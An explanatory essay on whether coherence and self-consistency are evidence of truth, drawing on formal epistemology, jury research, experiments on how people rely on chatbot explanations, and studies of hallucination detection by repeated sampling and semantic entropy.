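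Olsson proves that the same method works for any two priors below one half. If a measure gives a claim a higher score with one prior than with the other, he can choose an r that makes the higher-scoring claim the less probable one. He then extends the proof to the remaining priors. The only measures that avoid this error in cases of complete agreement give all those cases the same score, as overlap does, even though the probabilities in the table range from 33 to 93 percent.

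In each of these examples, the reports still raise the probability of what the sources say, from 5 percent to at least 15 percent in Bovens and Hartmann's case and from 10 percent to at least 33 percent when two witnesses name Steve. The theorems are consistent with this, but they show that we can't always use coherence to rank accounts by probability without also knowing how reliable the sources are. They also assume that the sources are independent. The claims in a chatbot answer all come from a single system, so a reader comparing two such answers has even less basis for ranking them by coherence.

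### Replies to the theorems

Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest assumption in their proof is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. Few people would say, for example, that sets A and B obviously differ in coherence. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann count one set as at least as coherent as another only if it does at least as well on their measure at every level of reliability, which leaves some pairs unranked. *Why There Cannot Be a Single Probabilistic Measure of Coherence* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2005) replaces the single score with a list of numbers. Olsson replies that a partial ranking falls short of what Lewis wanted. Lewis thought that enough coherence could make a claim highly probable even if people knew only that the sources had some credibility, not how reliable they were.

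Others dispute what "other things equal" should cover. Meijs and Douven (2006), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, argue that defenders of coherence can resist both theorems in several ways. Requiring more things to be equal leaves fewer comparisons in which a measure can fail. An earlier proposal of Shogenji's illustrates the danger in this. He wanted to compare only sets whose individual probabilities have the same product. That product is the denominator of his own measure, so the measure then just ranks the sets by their joint probability. Fixing the product also restricts coherence itself, since, as Olsson points out, the score can't exceed 10/9 if the product is 0.9. Stefan Schubert warns that enough conditions of this kind would make coherence truth-conducive by definition.

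A more modest reply is that coherence can be a useful rule of thumb without always being right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all the established measures, higher coherence usually goes with higher probability. This is compatible with both theorems, because a single counterexample is enough to prove them. His results support using the rule, at least where real cases resemble the simulated ones.

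Coherence might also be better evidence about sources than about claims. Olsson and Schubert (2007), in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence*, call a measure reliability-conducive if a higher score means a higher probability that the sources are reliable. In the two-witness model, coherence is reliability-conducive even though it is not truth-conducive. If each witness has a 10 percent chance of being reliable, a match on Steve raises that chance to 17 percent, while a match on the three men raises it only to 12. If the starting chance is 50 percent, the figures are 85 and 68. In this model, the more striking agreement is better evidence of reliability whatever the starting chance.

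Schubert later proved that, on any measure of coherence, more coherent reports do not always make it more likely that their sources are reliable, even when other factors are equal. Inferring truth from coherence also fails when a story has a single author, who can easily keep a name the same throughout whether or not the story is true.

Lydia McGrew asks how well the reports support some further hypothesis, rather than how well they fit each other. John's presence at the scene, his gun and his bank deposit cohere in McGrew's sense if together they make it more probable that he committed the robbery and each contributes to the increase. This kind of coherence raises the probability of the hypothesis by definition, and a judge must already know what the evidence supports to recognize it. The phone owner's evidence is that a chatbot wrote about a Hamburg test, and this supports the conclusion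 far less than an actual test would.

*Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin, 2023) is the most recent full defense. It first criticizes the overlap measure because it can never rise when someone adds a claim. In the example with 1,000 animals, the overlap falls from 0.02 to 0.018 when Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. The paper's new measure divides the overlap by what it would be if each claim were as probable as it is now but had no bearing on the others. A score above 1 means that the claims fit together better than unrelated claims would. Adding the penguin claim raises this score from 0.06 to 2.9.

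Hartmann and Trpin then tested how well coherence separates true accounts from false ones. In each simulation, they generated between 5 and 100 possible worlds with random probabilities, made one of them the actual world, and drew sets of two to seven claims at random. A set was true only if every claim in it held in the actual world. They scored each coherence measure by the chance that it would rate a true set as more coherent than a false one, where guessing would score 0.5. All four measures they tested did better than guessing, with averages between roughly 0.56 and 0.72. The new measure was among the best and much easier to compute than its closest rival.

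Even at 0.72, a false set would score higher than a true one more than a quarter of the time. The result also depends on how the simulation was set up. Because fairy tales are coherent too, Hartmann and Trpin gave every claim a true piece of evidence that made it more probable, a condition close to Lewis's requirement of some initial credibility. The claim about the Hamburg test has no such evidence. The computer also drew its claims at random, whereas the writer of an explanation chooses claims because they fit together. Hartmann and Trpin conclude that coherence is probably the best guide to truth when people lack more direct evidence and true evidence supports each claim. A non-expert reading a chatbot's answer usually can't tell whether each claim has that support.

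### Incoherence as a reason for doubt

Even critics of coherentism, including Olsson, accept that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs. Contradiction, the strongest form of incoherence, is evidence of error without any of the assumptions that cause trouble for coherence. If an answer contradicts itself, at least one of its claims is false, regardless of how many authors it has. Bovens and Hartmann note that the probability that all the claims are true stays at zero however reliable the sources are.

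Finding no contradiction is much weaker evidence, partly because consistent claims may be unrelated, like BonJour's "this chair is brown," "electrons are negatively charged" and "today is Thursday." Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, argue that philosophers too often treat beliefs and other attitudes as coherent whenever they aren't incoherent.

Whether failing a check tells a reader more than passing it depends on how often answers pass. Let p be the share of right answers that pass and q the share of wrong ones, with p larger than q. Passing multiplies the odds that an answer is right by p/q, and failing divides them by (1 − q)/(1 − p). A little algebra shows that failing has the larger effect exactly when

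p + q > 1

In the earlier example of 200 chatbot answers, p was 0.9 and q was 0.6, so failing the check changed the odds more than passing it did. The difference is greater if a model rarely contradicts itself within an answer. If 99 percent of its right answers and 97 percent of its wrong ones are free of contradiction, a contradiction divides the odds that an answer is right by 3, while the absence of one multiplies them by only 1.02.

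A demanding check reverses the asymmetry. If 50 percent of right accounts pass and 10 percent of wrong ones do, passing multiplies the odds that an account is right by 5, and failing divides them by only 1.8. Comparing two strangers' memories of a full license plate is a check of this kind. Honest people often get a character wrong, so a mismatch is only weak evidence against them, but people who were guessing would almost never match. A small mismatch can even make the strangers' story more credible because it suggests that they haven't conferred, but this doesn't apply to mistakes in a single author's account.

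Claims can also clash without contradicting each other. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety can't fly" make each other less likely, but both are true if Tweety is a penguin. Such a clash is a reason to look for a missing fact rather than to dismiss both claims. Outright contradictions are more serious, but they may concern only a detail. If the chatbot wrote that the Hamburg laboratory tested forty phones and later that it tested fifty, the reader would have good reason to distrust the test but little reason to doubt that heat ages batteries.

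A contradiction also doesn't show which claim is false. In *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, Huntsman (2025) had language models rate how well claims fit together, then computed the best division of the claims into accepted and rejected. In one test, on six claims about how to end the war in Ukraine, the best division put three on each side. The score would have been the same with the sides swapped, so Huntsman used a fact from the historical record to decide which side to accept. A phone owner with only the Hamburg and Lyon answers has no such fact to use.

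## How people use coherence to judge testimony and AI answers

Jurors are in much the same position as the phone owner. They can't watch the crime, so they have to judge accounts of it. In the 1980s the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors do this by building a story. Under their story model, a juror hears the evidence in a jumbled order, arranges it into a narrative about what people did and why, and fills the gaps with inferences. The juror then picks the verdict that best fits the story, so the evidence affects the verdict only through the story.

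In *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, Hastie and Pennington (1996) say that jurors accept a story because it explains most of the evidence and is coherent, meaning consistent, plausible and complete. A consistent story doesn't contradict itself or any evidence that the juror believes. A plausible story matches what the juror knows about how things usually happen. A complete story has all the parts that people expect, including motives. Jurors become less confident in a story if they can see another coherent one.

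This notion of coherence covers more than how well the claims in an account fit together. It also includes plausibility, which depends on what the juror already believes, so two jurors can disagree about how coherent the same story is. Hastie (2008), in *What's the story?*, suggests that this helps explain why Black and white Americans reacted so differently to Simpson's acquittal. Black Americans knew of many more cases of police racism, so they found it easier to believe that a detective had planted evidence. Hastie and Pennington had little information about the actual jurors and call their analysis of the trial speculative.

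The model has better support from experiments with mock jurors. In one study that Hastie describes, 20 college students thought aloud about a civil case. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative of the events, and only one considered every legal element in the judge's instructions. Hastie also cites McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), who found that mock jurors convicted more often after hearing a weak defense story than after hearing none, so a poor alternative can make the main story look better.

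### Evidence in story order

OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) describes two experiments that Pennington and Hastie based on the real trial of a man named Johnson, who had killed a man named Caldwell. The prosecution called it murder and the defense called it self-defense. Pennington and Hastie turned the evidence into 119 short statements, such as "Johnson laughed at Caldwell."

In one experiment, participants read the statements, gave a verdict and then took a surprise memory test. Those who had voted guilty remembered more statements from the prosecution's story. They also falsely remembered more statements that had never appeared but could be inferred from that story. Those who had voted not guilty made the same kind of mistake in favor of the defense.

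The other experiment varied the order of the statements. Each side's evidence came either in story order, following the events as that side described them, or in witness order, close to the sequence of the original trial. When only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, 78 percent of participants voted guilty, compared with 31 percent when only the defense's was. Participants were most confident when the evidence came in story order.

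Reordering the statements didn't change their content or how they supported each other. The coherence between the claims was the same in both versions, but participants could see it more easily in one. The gap of 47 percentage points is large, given that the order of the statements has no bearing on Johnson's guilt. AI answers usually come in something like story order, with the conclusion first and then the reasons, connected by words such as "because" and "therefore", so they seem coherent to readers with little effort.

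In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington conclude that consistency and plausibility sway jurors, who give too little weight to the credibility of sources and the strength of each inference. The order experiment supports part of this, since order shouldn't have mattered, but it didn't test how jurors treat unreliable sources. Hastie and Pennington also gave two of their cases to four trial judges, who built stories too but spent much more time than jurors on credibility and on the steps from evidence to conclusion. Four judges are too few to establish much, though one would expect this difference from legal training.

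Jurors also adjust their view of the evidence to suit their story, an effect psychologists call a coherence shift. As a case goes on, a juror's ratings of separate pieces of evidence agree more with each other and with the juror's early leaning. So when a juror finds a case very coherent, some of that coherence may come from the juror's own adjustments.

### Whether people give enough weight to agreement

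The story model concerns how a juror assembles one account, but people also have to decide how much it means when several witnesses agree. Harris and Hahn (2009), in *Bayesian rationality in evaluating multiple testimonies*, compared people's judgments with a version of Bayes's theorem that makes the effect of coherence between reports explicit. They concluded that participants were sensitive to all the factors that should matter, including coherence. People can be sensitive to a factor and still give it too much or too little weight, which later experiments by Hahn and others measured.

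In *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses* (Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch, 2025), 60 people imagined managing a business where some petty cash was missing. Before any reports, the chance of theft was 50 percent. An employee named Chris reports theft 95 percent of the time when it has happened and 10 percent of the time when it hasn't, so his report has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. For each of the other employees, the figures are 15 percent and 10 percent, a ratio of 1.5. Participants heard from three witnesses, one at a time. After each additional report, they said whether theft was more likely, less likely or equally likely, and gave a new probability.

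| Employees who report a theft | Probability by Bayes's theorem | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chris | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| Chris and Alan | 93.4% | 90% |
| Chris, Alan and Brad | 95.5% | 90% |
| Edward | 60% | 55% |
| Edward and David | 69.2% | 62% |
| Edward, David and Brad | 77.1% | 67.5% |

Each added report has a ratio above 1, so it should have made theft more likely. Yet at each stage between 43 and 53 percent of participants said it didn't, and most of them said the probability stayed the same. Only 19 of the 60 gave the right response all four times. In the series that starts with Edward, the median answers imply a ratio of about 1.2 or 1.3 for each report instead of 1.5.

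The same researchers found larger mistakes in earlier experiments. In 2018, only 13 percent of participants recognized that Chris and Alan together are more convincing than Chris alone. In 2023, between 32 and 42 percent lowered their estimate when one or two weaker witnesses backed Chris up. Phillips and colleagues suggest that some people may average the strength of the witnesses' reports, so a weak report dilutes a strong one.

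Some of these errors may arise because Alan is an unusual witness. He misses 85 percent of thefts, so he sounds useless, and it takes some thought to see that his report still favors theft by 15 to 10. The calculation also assumes that the employees report independently. A participant who suspected that Alan had talked to Chris would have been right to give Alan's report less weight.

If participants treated the witnesses as independent, they gave agreement too little weight in the situation where it is the strongest evidence. This is compatible with Hastie and Pennington's view that jurors are too impressed by a good story, because a juror's story is a single account rather than a set of independent reports.

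### Consistency and honesty

People treat self-contradiction as a reason for doubt. In mock trials in the 1990s, Berman, Cutler and others found that inconsistent testimony led to fewer convictions. Brewer and colleagues reported in 1999 that witnesses are also more credible when they agree with each other, but that consistency with their own earlier statements has a larger effect. If the witnesses are independent, agreement between them should probably count for more, since anyone can repeat an earlier statement.

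Consistent witnesses are not necessarily more honest. The psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall proposed that liars try to repeat what they said before, while honest people reconstruct the event from memory each time and so add some details and lose others. If they are right, a story that never changes is weak evidence of honesty and may sometimes be a reason for suspicion.

Agreement between two honest witnesses can also be a poor guide to accuracy. Criminal Legal News reports a British study of pairs of child witnesses in which consistency within a pair didn't necessarily mean the children were accurate. Earlier studies found such pairs consistent about 66 percent of the time, but their interviewers asked focused questions that limited the possible answers. Two children asked whether a car was red or blue will often match by chance. Lewis's argument about witnesses depends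 on there being many possible stories, so a match on an open question is stronger evidence.

### Explanations from a chatbot

AI answers usually include reasons, which readers can use to look for mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether this helps. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those 13. Their confidence in those nine cases averaged 6.15 on a scale of 1 to 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 average when they agreed with a right answer.

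Some participants caught contradictions. One noticed that ChatGPT had written both that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each city had hosted twice. Another noticed that the date of Tesla's first car had changed from 2008 to 2006 between replies, checked individual facts over three more rounds, and reached the right answer.

A wrong answer with no contradiction was harder to catch. One question was about a woman who puts a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubles the amount on each square after that. ChatGPT used the wrong board size in its calculation. The participant accepted the result and discovered the mistake only after looking at a source. Checking the answer for contradictions would not have revealed the mistake, because the calculation was consistent with the wrong board size.

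Kim and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight two-option questions with help from "Theta," a fictional AI system whose replies the researchers had prepared. Four of the replies were right and four were wrong. Within each group of four, one reply gave only the answer, one added an explanation, one added links to three sources, and one added both. Participants weren't allowed to search the web. They also never learned whether Theta had been right, although people can sometimes find this out about a real adviser.

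The questions came from children's books of surprising facts. The researchers tried 32 of them on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. To get the explanations, they asked ChatGPT why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong, and ChatGPT wrote a paragraph supporting each one.

| What Theta's reply contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
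|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The column for wrong answers gives the participants' false-positive rates, which are high partly because the researchers chose questions that people usually guess wrong. When Theta gave only an answer, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the wrong ones sounded more likely. The rates would presumably be lower for ordinary questions.

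Comparing replies with and without an explanation is more informative, since the questions are of the same kind. Averaged over replies with and without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers by about 9 percentage points and with wrong answers by about 7. The explanations mostly made participants readier to agree with Theta. If participants had used them to detect errors, agreement with wrong answers should have fallen. Without sources, explanations also raised confidence by 0.7 points for right answers and almost 0.6 for wrong ones, and cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from around 70 percent to 28 percent.

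Being more willing to agree with a model can still be useful if the model is usually right. If Theta had been right 90 percent of the time and participants had agreed at the same rates as before, they would have answered 63 percent of questions correctly with the answer alone, 69 percent with sources, 72 percent with an explanation and 74 percent with both. The gain from explanations would have come entirely from trusting Theta more.

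### Explanations that contradict themselves

Kim and colleagues found contradictions in 3 of the 12 prepared explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right answers. Asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, but in its explanation it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. By those figures, Brazil has only about half the population. In another reply, Theta answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64 percent for skin and 83 percent for lungs. In the third, it said that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't bear live young, then mentioned that echidnas lay eggs.

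Participants agreed with wrong answers 83.3 percent of the time when the explanation was consistent, 73.2 percent when there was no explanation, and 69.7 percent when the explanation contradicted itself. These figures include replies with and without sources, while the table's 78.2 percent for wrong answers with no explanation counts only replies without sources. A consistent explanation raised agreement by about 10 points over no explanation. A contradictory explanation lowered it by 3.5 points, but this could easily be chance, since only 155 responses had one.

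Participants rated how well each reply justified its answer on a scale of 1 to 7. Wrong answers averaged 5.59 with a consistent explanation, 5.13 with a contradictory one and about 3.4 with none, so even a contradictory explanation raised the average rating substantially.

Nineteen participants wrote afterward that they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself, and one worked out that Brazil's share was closer to 50 percent. But most of those who saw a contradictory explanation still gave the wrong answer. The contradictions were fairly easy to see, since each was in one short paragraph and none required specialist knowledge. Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice them, and point out that contradictions may have little or no effect in a long or technical answer.

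The comparison between 83.3 and 69.7 percent has a more serious weakness. The researchers found the contradictions in the replies to three questions, rather than creating them or assigning them at random, and compared those replies with the replies to nine other questions. People may have been less inclined to believe the wrong answers to those three questions anyway, and three questions are too few to rule this out, even with 308 participants. The experiment also didn't include any right answers with contradictory explanations, so it can't show how often a contradiction would lead people to reject something true.

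Kim and colleagues also counted an explanation as inconsistent only if its statements couldn't all be true, so some of the nine "consistent" explanations were not very coherent. One question was whether more people have been to the surface of the moon or to the bottom of the Mariana Trench, the deepest part of the ocean. Theta wrongly answered the moon, explaining that 12 astronauts had walked there and "fewer than 20" people had reached the bottom of the trench. Those statements are compatible but don't support the conclusion, because "fewer than 20" could still be more than 12.

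An earlier fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues (2023) had similar results. As Kim and colleagues describe it, explanations from a language model made people rely on it more, even when it was wrong, and inconsistencies reduced this overreliance. The earlier experiment had only 16 participants in each condition, so the later one gives a better estimate of the size of the effects. Both used models that are now old. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will have fewer chances to catch mistakes by noticing contradictions.

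### What sources added

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources were the only addition that helped participants distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources raised agreement with right answers from 67.2 to 73.4 percent and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2 to 68.2 percent. When Theta gave an explanation, sources had smaller effects in the same directions.

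Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and participants clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked still got most answers wrong, but they got 37 percent right, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect how careful or suspicious they already were.

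Links also made replies more convincing to people who hadn't read the linked pages. Several participants wrote that an answer with sources seemed more credible. When Theta gave no explanation, links raised confidence from 4.55 to 5.50 for right answers and from 4.92 to 5.43 for wrong ones. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, because the researchers took them from an AI search engine and checked them. Invented or irrelevant links could raise confidence by the same amount without giving readers any way to correct a mistake. A made-up citation such as the Hamburg test may also impress readers, though they would find no source to check.

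### Students and circuit problems

People with some training can also accept coherent mistakes. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 undergraduates who had taken or were taking a course on digital circuits to compare answers by versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini to ten problems on the subject. For each problem, the students chose two models and said which had answered correctly; they could also choose "both" or "none of them". An AI judge compared the answers with the official solutions.

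No model matched the official solution to any of the first seven problems. The students judged these wrong answers to be correct 68 percent of the time.

The wrong answers were often coherent because the models had solved a more familiar problem. The first question was about a counter, a circuit that steps through a fixed series of numbers. Its unusual wiring made it go from 0 to 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4 and then back to 0. GPT and Claude treated it as a standard counter that runs from 0 to 7, so their answers could be coherent while describing the wrong circuit. For the second question, each model produced a 16-row table. Thota and colleagues found that the tables were internally consistent but that none matched the official one.

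A student could have caught these errors by tracing the signals through the diagram, which is slow, but not by rereading the explanation. All three models were right on the last two problems, which matched standard textbook designs. Their habit of using a familiar pattern made their answers coherent whether or not the pattern fitted the diagram, but the answers were true only when it did.

The 68 percent figure probably overstates how badly the students judged, because the marking was strict. Two of the seven problems asked for circuits that divide a frequency by five or six under particular wiring rules. The models' designs did the division but broke the rules, so a student who marked them correct was partly right. According to Gemini's analysis, the diagram in the first problem didn't specify the timing needed to reach the official answer.

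The students rated GPT the most consistent of the three models and chose it most often as correct. But Thota and colleagues didn't vary how coherent the answers were, so this can't show that students chose GPT because of its coherence. The students also knew which model had written each answer, so brand reputation may have influenced them.

### Missing contradictions and overvaluing coherence

Readers can go wrong with coherence in two ways. They may fail to check for internal consistency, and so overlook that 213 million is less than two thirds of 430 million. Or they may check carefully, find no contradiction, and become far too confident. Pointing out contradictions would help only with the first mistake.

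Kim and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how often people notice contradictions. When the explanation for a wrong answer didn't contradict itself, 83.3 percent of people agreed with the answer. When it did, agreement was 13.6 points lower, a drop of about a sixth. If the questions were otherwise comparable and everyone who noticed a contradiction rejected the answer, about one person in six noticed. The true share may be higher, because some people may have noticed the contradiction but accepted the conclusion and assumed one of the figures was a slip.

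Opposing lawyers help jurors notice inconsistencies in testimony. In the Simpson trial, the prosecution committed itself early to a detailed story of the investigation, and the defense then pointed out many small inconsistencies in how the crime-scene staff described their work. Someone reading a chatbot's answer usually has no opposing party to point out inconsistencies. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions for the reader.

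How a reader should respond to a clash between claims depends on where the errors come from. In a computer simulation, Trpin and Justin had some agents treat a drop in coherence as a sign that something had gone wrong with the evidence. This made the agents' beliefs more accurate when errors were random, but tended to mislead them when the evidence was systematically biased. Similarly, a phone owner who has read several answers claiming that overnight charging doubles battery wear might reject an accurate report of a much smaller effect because it doesn't fit the earlier answers.

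Showing that people give coherence too much weight is harder, because it requires knowing how much weight coherence deserves. The Theta experiment makes this possible for one feature, the presence of an explanation. Every answer, right or wrong, had an explanation ready, and chance determined whether a participant saw it. The presence of an explanation was therefore no evidence that the answer was right (its likelihood ratio was exactly 1), yet it raised both agreement and confidence. Participants may have been following a habit that works with people, since someone who can explain an answer often knows the subject. The habit fails with a system that can write explanations for right and wrong answers alike.

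The ratio for consistency was slightly above 1. All 12 explanations of right answers were free of contradiction, but so were 9 of the 12 explanations of wrong answers, so a consistent explanation multiplied the odds that Theta was right by 12/9, or 1.33. Since Theta was right half the time, this raised the chance that it was right from 50 to 57 percent. Participants agreed with 81 percent of the answers that had consistent explanations.

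The gap between 57 and 81 percent doesn't prove that participants overvalued consistency. Someone who must choose between two options and thinks an answer is 57 percent likely to be right does best by accepting it every time. Participants also didn't know that Theta was wrong so often. To measure how much weight they gave consistency, the researchers would have needed to ask them for probabilities, as Phillips and colleagues did.

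The experiment suggests that people give too much weight to explanations. But an explanation adds length, detail and technical vocabulary as well as coherence, and any of these could have made Theta more persuasive. A better test would change only the coherence of an answer. In the Brazil reply, a researcher could do this by changing the stated population of South America from 430 million to 300 million, so that Brazil's 213 million would be 71 percent of the total. The reply would be just as long and as easy to read, and its figures would now support its conclusion, which would still be false.

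## Asking a model the same question again

A reader of the Brazil reply with the altered population figure would find nothing wrong inside it, but could open a new conversation and ask the chatbot again. Language models choose each piece of text partly at random, so a figure that a model made up once may come out differently the next time. If the phone owner asked twice more, and the second answer put the battery test in Leeds and the third left it out, the owner would have good reason to doubt the Hamburg version.

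Asking the question again in a separate conversation still checks only internal consistency, but it avoids a weakness of rereading one answer, where later sentences tend to support an earlier mistake. Answers from separate conversations don't influence each other unless the chatbot carries over memory from earlier chats.

### Measuring the spread

Researchers began to automate the check in 2023. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the automated check to SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and others designed to sample several outputs and flag sentences that the others contradict. The idea is that a model answers more consistently on subjects it has learned well. Kuhn and others proposed semantic entropy, also in 2023, and in 2024 Farquhar and others showed that it could detect some false answers to new kinds of questions.

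*HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps of semantic entropy. A program first samples several answers to one question. Another language model then compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one answer. Finally, the program measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the answers in group k. If all 16 answers mean the same thing, there is one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the score is 0. If the answers split into groups of 8, 4 and 4, the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Each group contributes about 0.347, for a total of about 1.04. The maximum score is 2.77, when all 16 answers differ in meaning.

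The formula for the score in *HalluScan* includes no measure of factual accuracy, so sixteen identical answers score 0 whether they are true or false. *HalluScan* nevertheless describes a low score as a sign of factual grounding.

In 2024, Kossen and others reduced the computation this method needs by training a small classifier to estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal state instead of from many sampled answers. Other researchers sample repeatedly and choose the most common answer. Measuring semantic entropy and choosing the most common answer both rely on the assumption that mistakes vary more than correct answers do.

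### Mistakes that never change

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that break this assumption. For each question, they recorded a model's default answer, given with randomness turned off, and drew 15 more answers with some randomness. They called a wrong default answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

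They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on trivia and on science questions from a collection called SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Asking again therefore catches a smaller share of a larger model's errors. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 20 self-consistent errors, and a larger one makes 5 and 20. Asking again could expose 60 percent of the small model's errors but only 20 percent of the larger one's.

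Tan and colleagues then compared ways of detecting the two kinds of error. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability the model gave to its own words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
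| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal state | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The fall to 0.46 follows almost entirely from the definition. Tan and colleagues selected errors that didn't vary, so a measure of variation could hardly find them. The score is below chance because some correct answers varied a little and so looked more suspicious than the errors. The other rows are more informative, since the definition didn't require those methods to get worse. Even a classifier with access to the model's internal state was worse at telling these errors from correct answers.

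Estimates of how common such errors are vary widely. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave identical outputs ten times in a row for about 12 percent of its false answers on one reading test. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compared answers by meaning instead of wording, and found that repeated answers all meant the same thing for between 39 and 99 percent of questions with false answers, depending on the dataset. In those cases the probabilities of individual words often still gave some warning, but most chatbots don't show them to users.

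### How much agreement is worth

Readers can judge the check by comparing how often right and wrong answers pass it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides the figures to calculate this. Members of a graduate computer science course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. They used several questions sets, including GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each. Ding later ran a smaller test on Anthropic's Claude models, with 48 of the questions and 10 answers to each. The last column below gives the likelihood ratio when at least 80 percent of a model's answers agree.

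| Model | Most common answer right | Questions with 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason in steps | 58% | 59% | 28% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 88% | 36% | 1.3 |

All the ratios are above 1, so agreement is some evidence of truth. But GPT-4.1 agreed with itself on about 71 percent of the questions it got wrong, compared with 83 percent of those it got right, so a user would have learned very little from seeing it repeat an answer. Disagreement was slightly more informative, dividing the odds that the most common answer was right by about 1.7.

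These questions are very hard, and Ding notes that the official answers to a few may be wrong. On easier questions, a repeated answer would be right more often, mostly because the model would be right more often overall. The ratio could also be higher if the mistakes on easier questions vary more.

Some of the agreement also came from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 56 percent of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35 percent. A model that favors option C looks consistent as long as the options stay in the same order, so reordering them is a better test than repeating the question exactly.

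Changing the wording can help for a similar reason. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question from errors that recur in any wording. If an error disappears, the model could produce the right answer all along. Rephrasing can't expose the errors that recur, which the paper calls confabulation. (Farquhar and others use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for errors that semantic entropy can detect.) Ding's participants wrote their own instructions, but on 28 percent of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was still confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question.

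### Why a model repeats a mistake

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training text or from biases that later training introduces. They tested neither explanation, but other researchers have since tested parts of both.

The simplest way for a model to be consistently wrong is to learn a common misconception. Many people still believe they should drain a new phone's battery completely before the first charge, which was advice for an older type of battery. A model that learned from enough pages containing this advice could repeat it every time. However, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that later training removes some common misconceptions.

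Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favors the truth when a text contains both right and wrong answers. He trained small models from scratch on correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematical problems. When the mistakes were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59 percent of its probability to the correct solution, compared with the 50 percent expected from matching the training text. When the mistakes all followed one coherent false rule, the correct solution generally had no advantage at any model size. This is because a model can learn a coherent false rule, while random errors have no pattern to learn and partly cancel out. The result supports the explanation from misconceptions, although the experiment used small models and artificial text, and measured which solution a model assigned more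 probability rather than whether it repeated one.

A model can also repeat a false statement that appears nowhere in its training text, because it has learned a misleading association. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and controlled how strongly a surname predicted facts such as a person's birthplace. In small models trained on these profiles, the stronger the link, the worse the detection methods performed on false answers. The models also became less likely to answer that they had no information about an unfamiliar person. They had effectively learned to guess from the surname, which leads to the same guess each time the question is asked.

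That experiment tested word probabilities and internal states, not repeated sampling. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from GPT-5 and three other existing models. The models repeated their most common answer more often when the subjects of the question and that answer tended to appear in the same Wikipedia articles. This fits the surname result, but the study did not control the associations, and questions about subjects that often appear together may also be easier to answer correctly.

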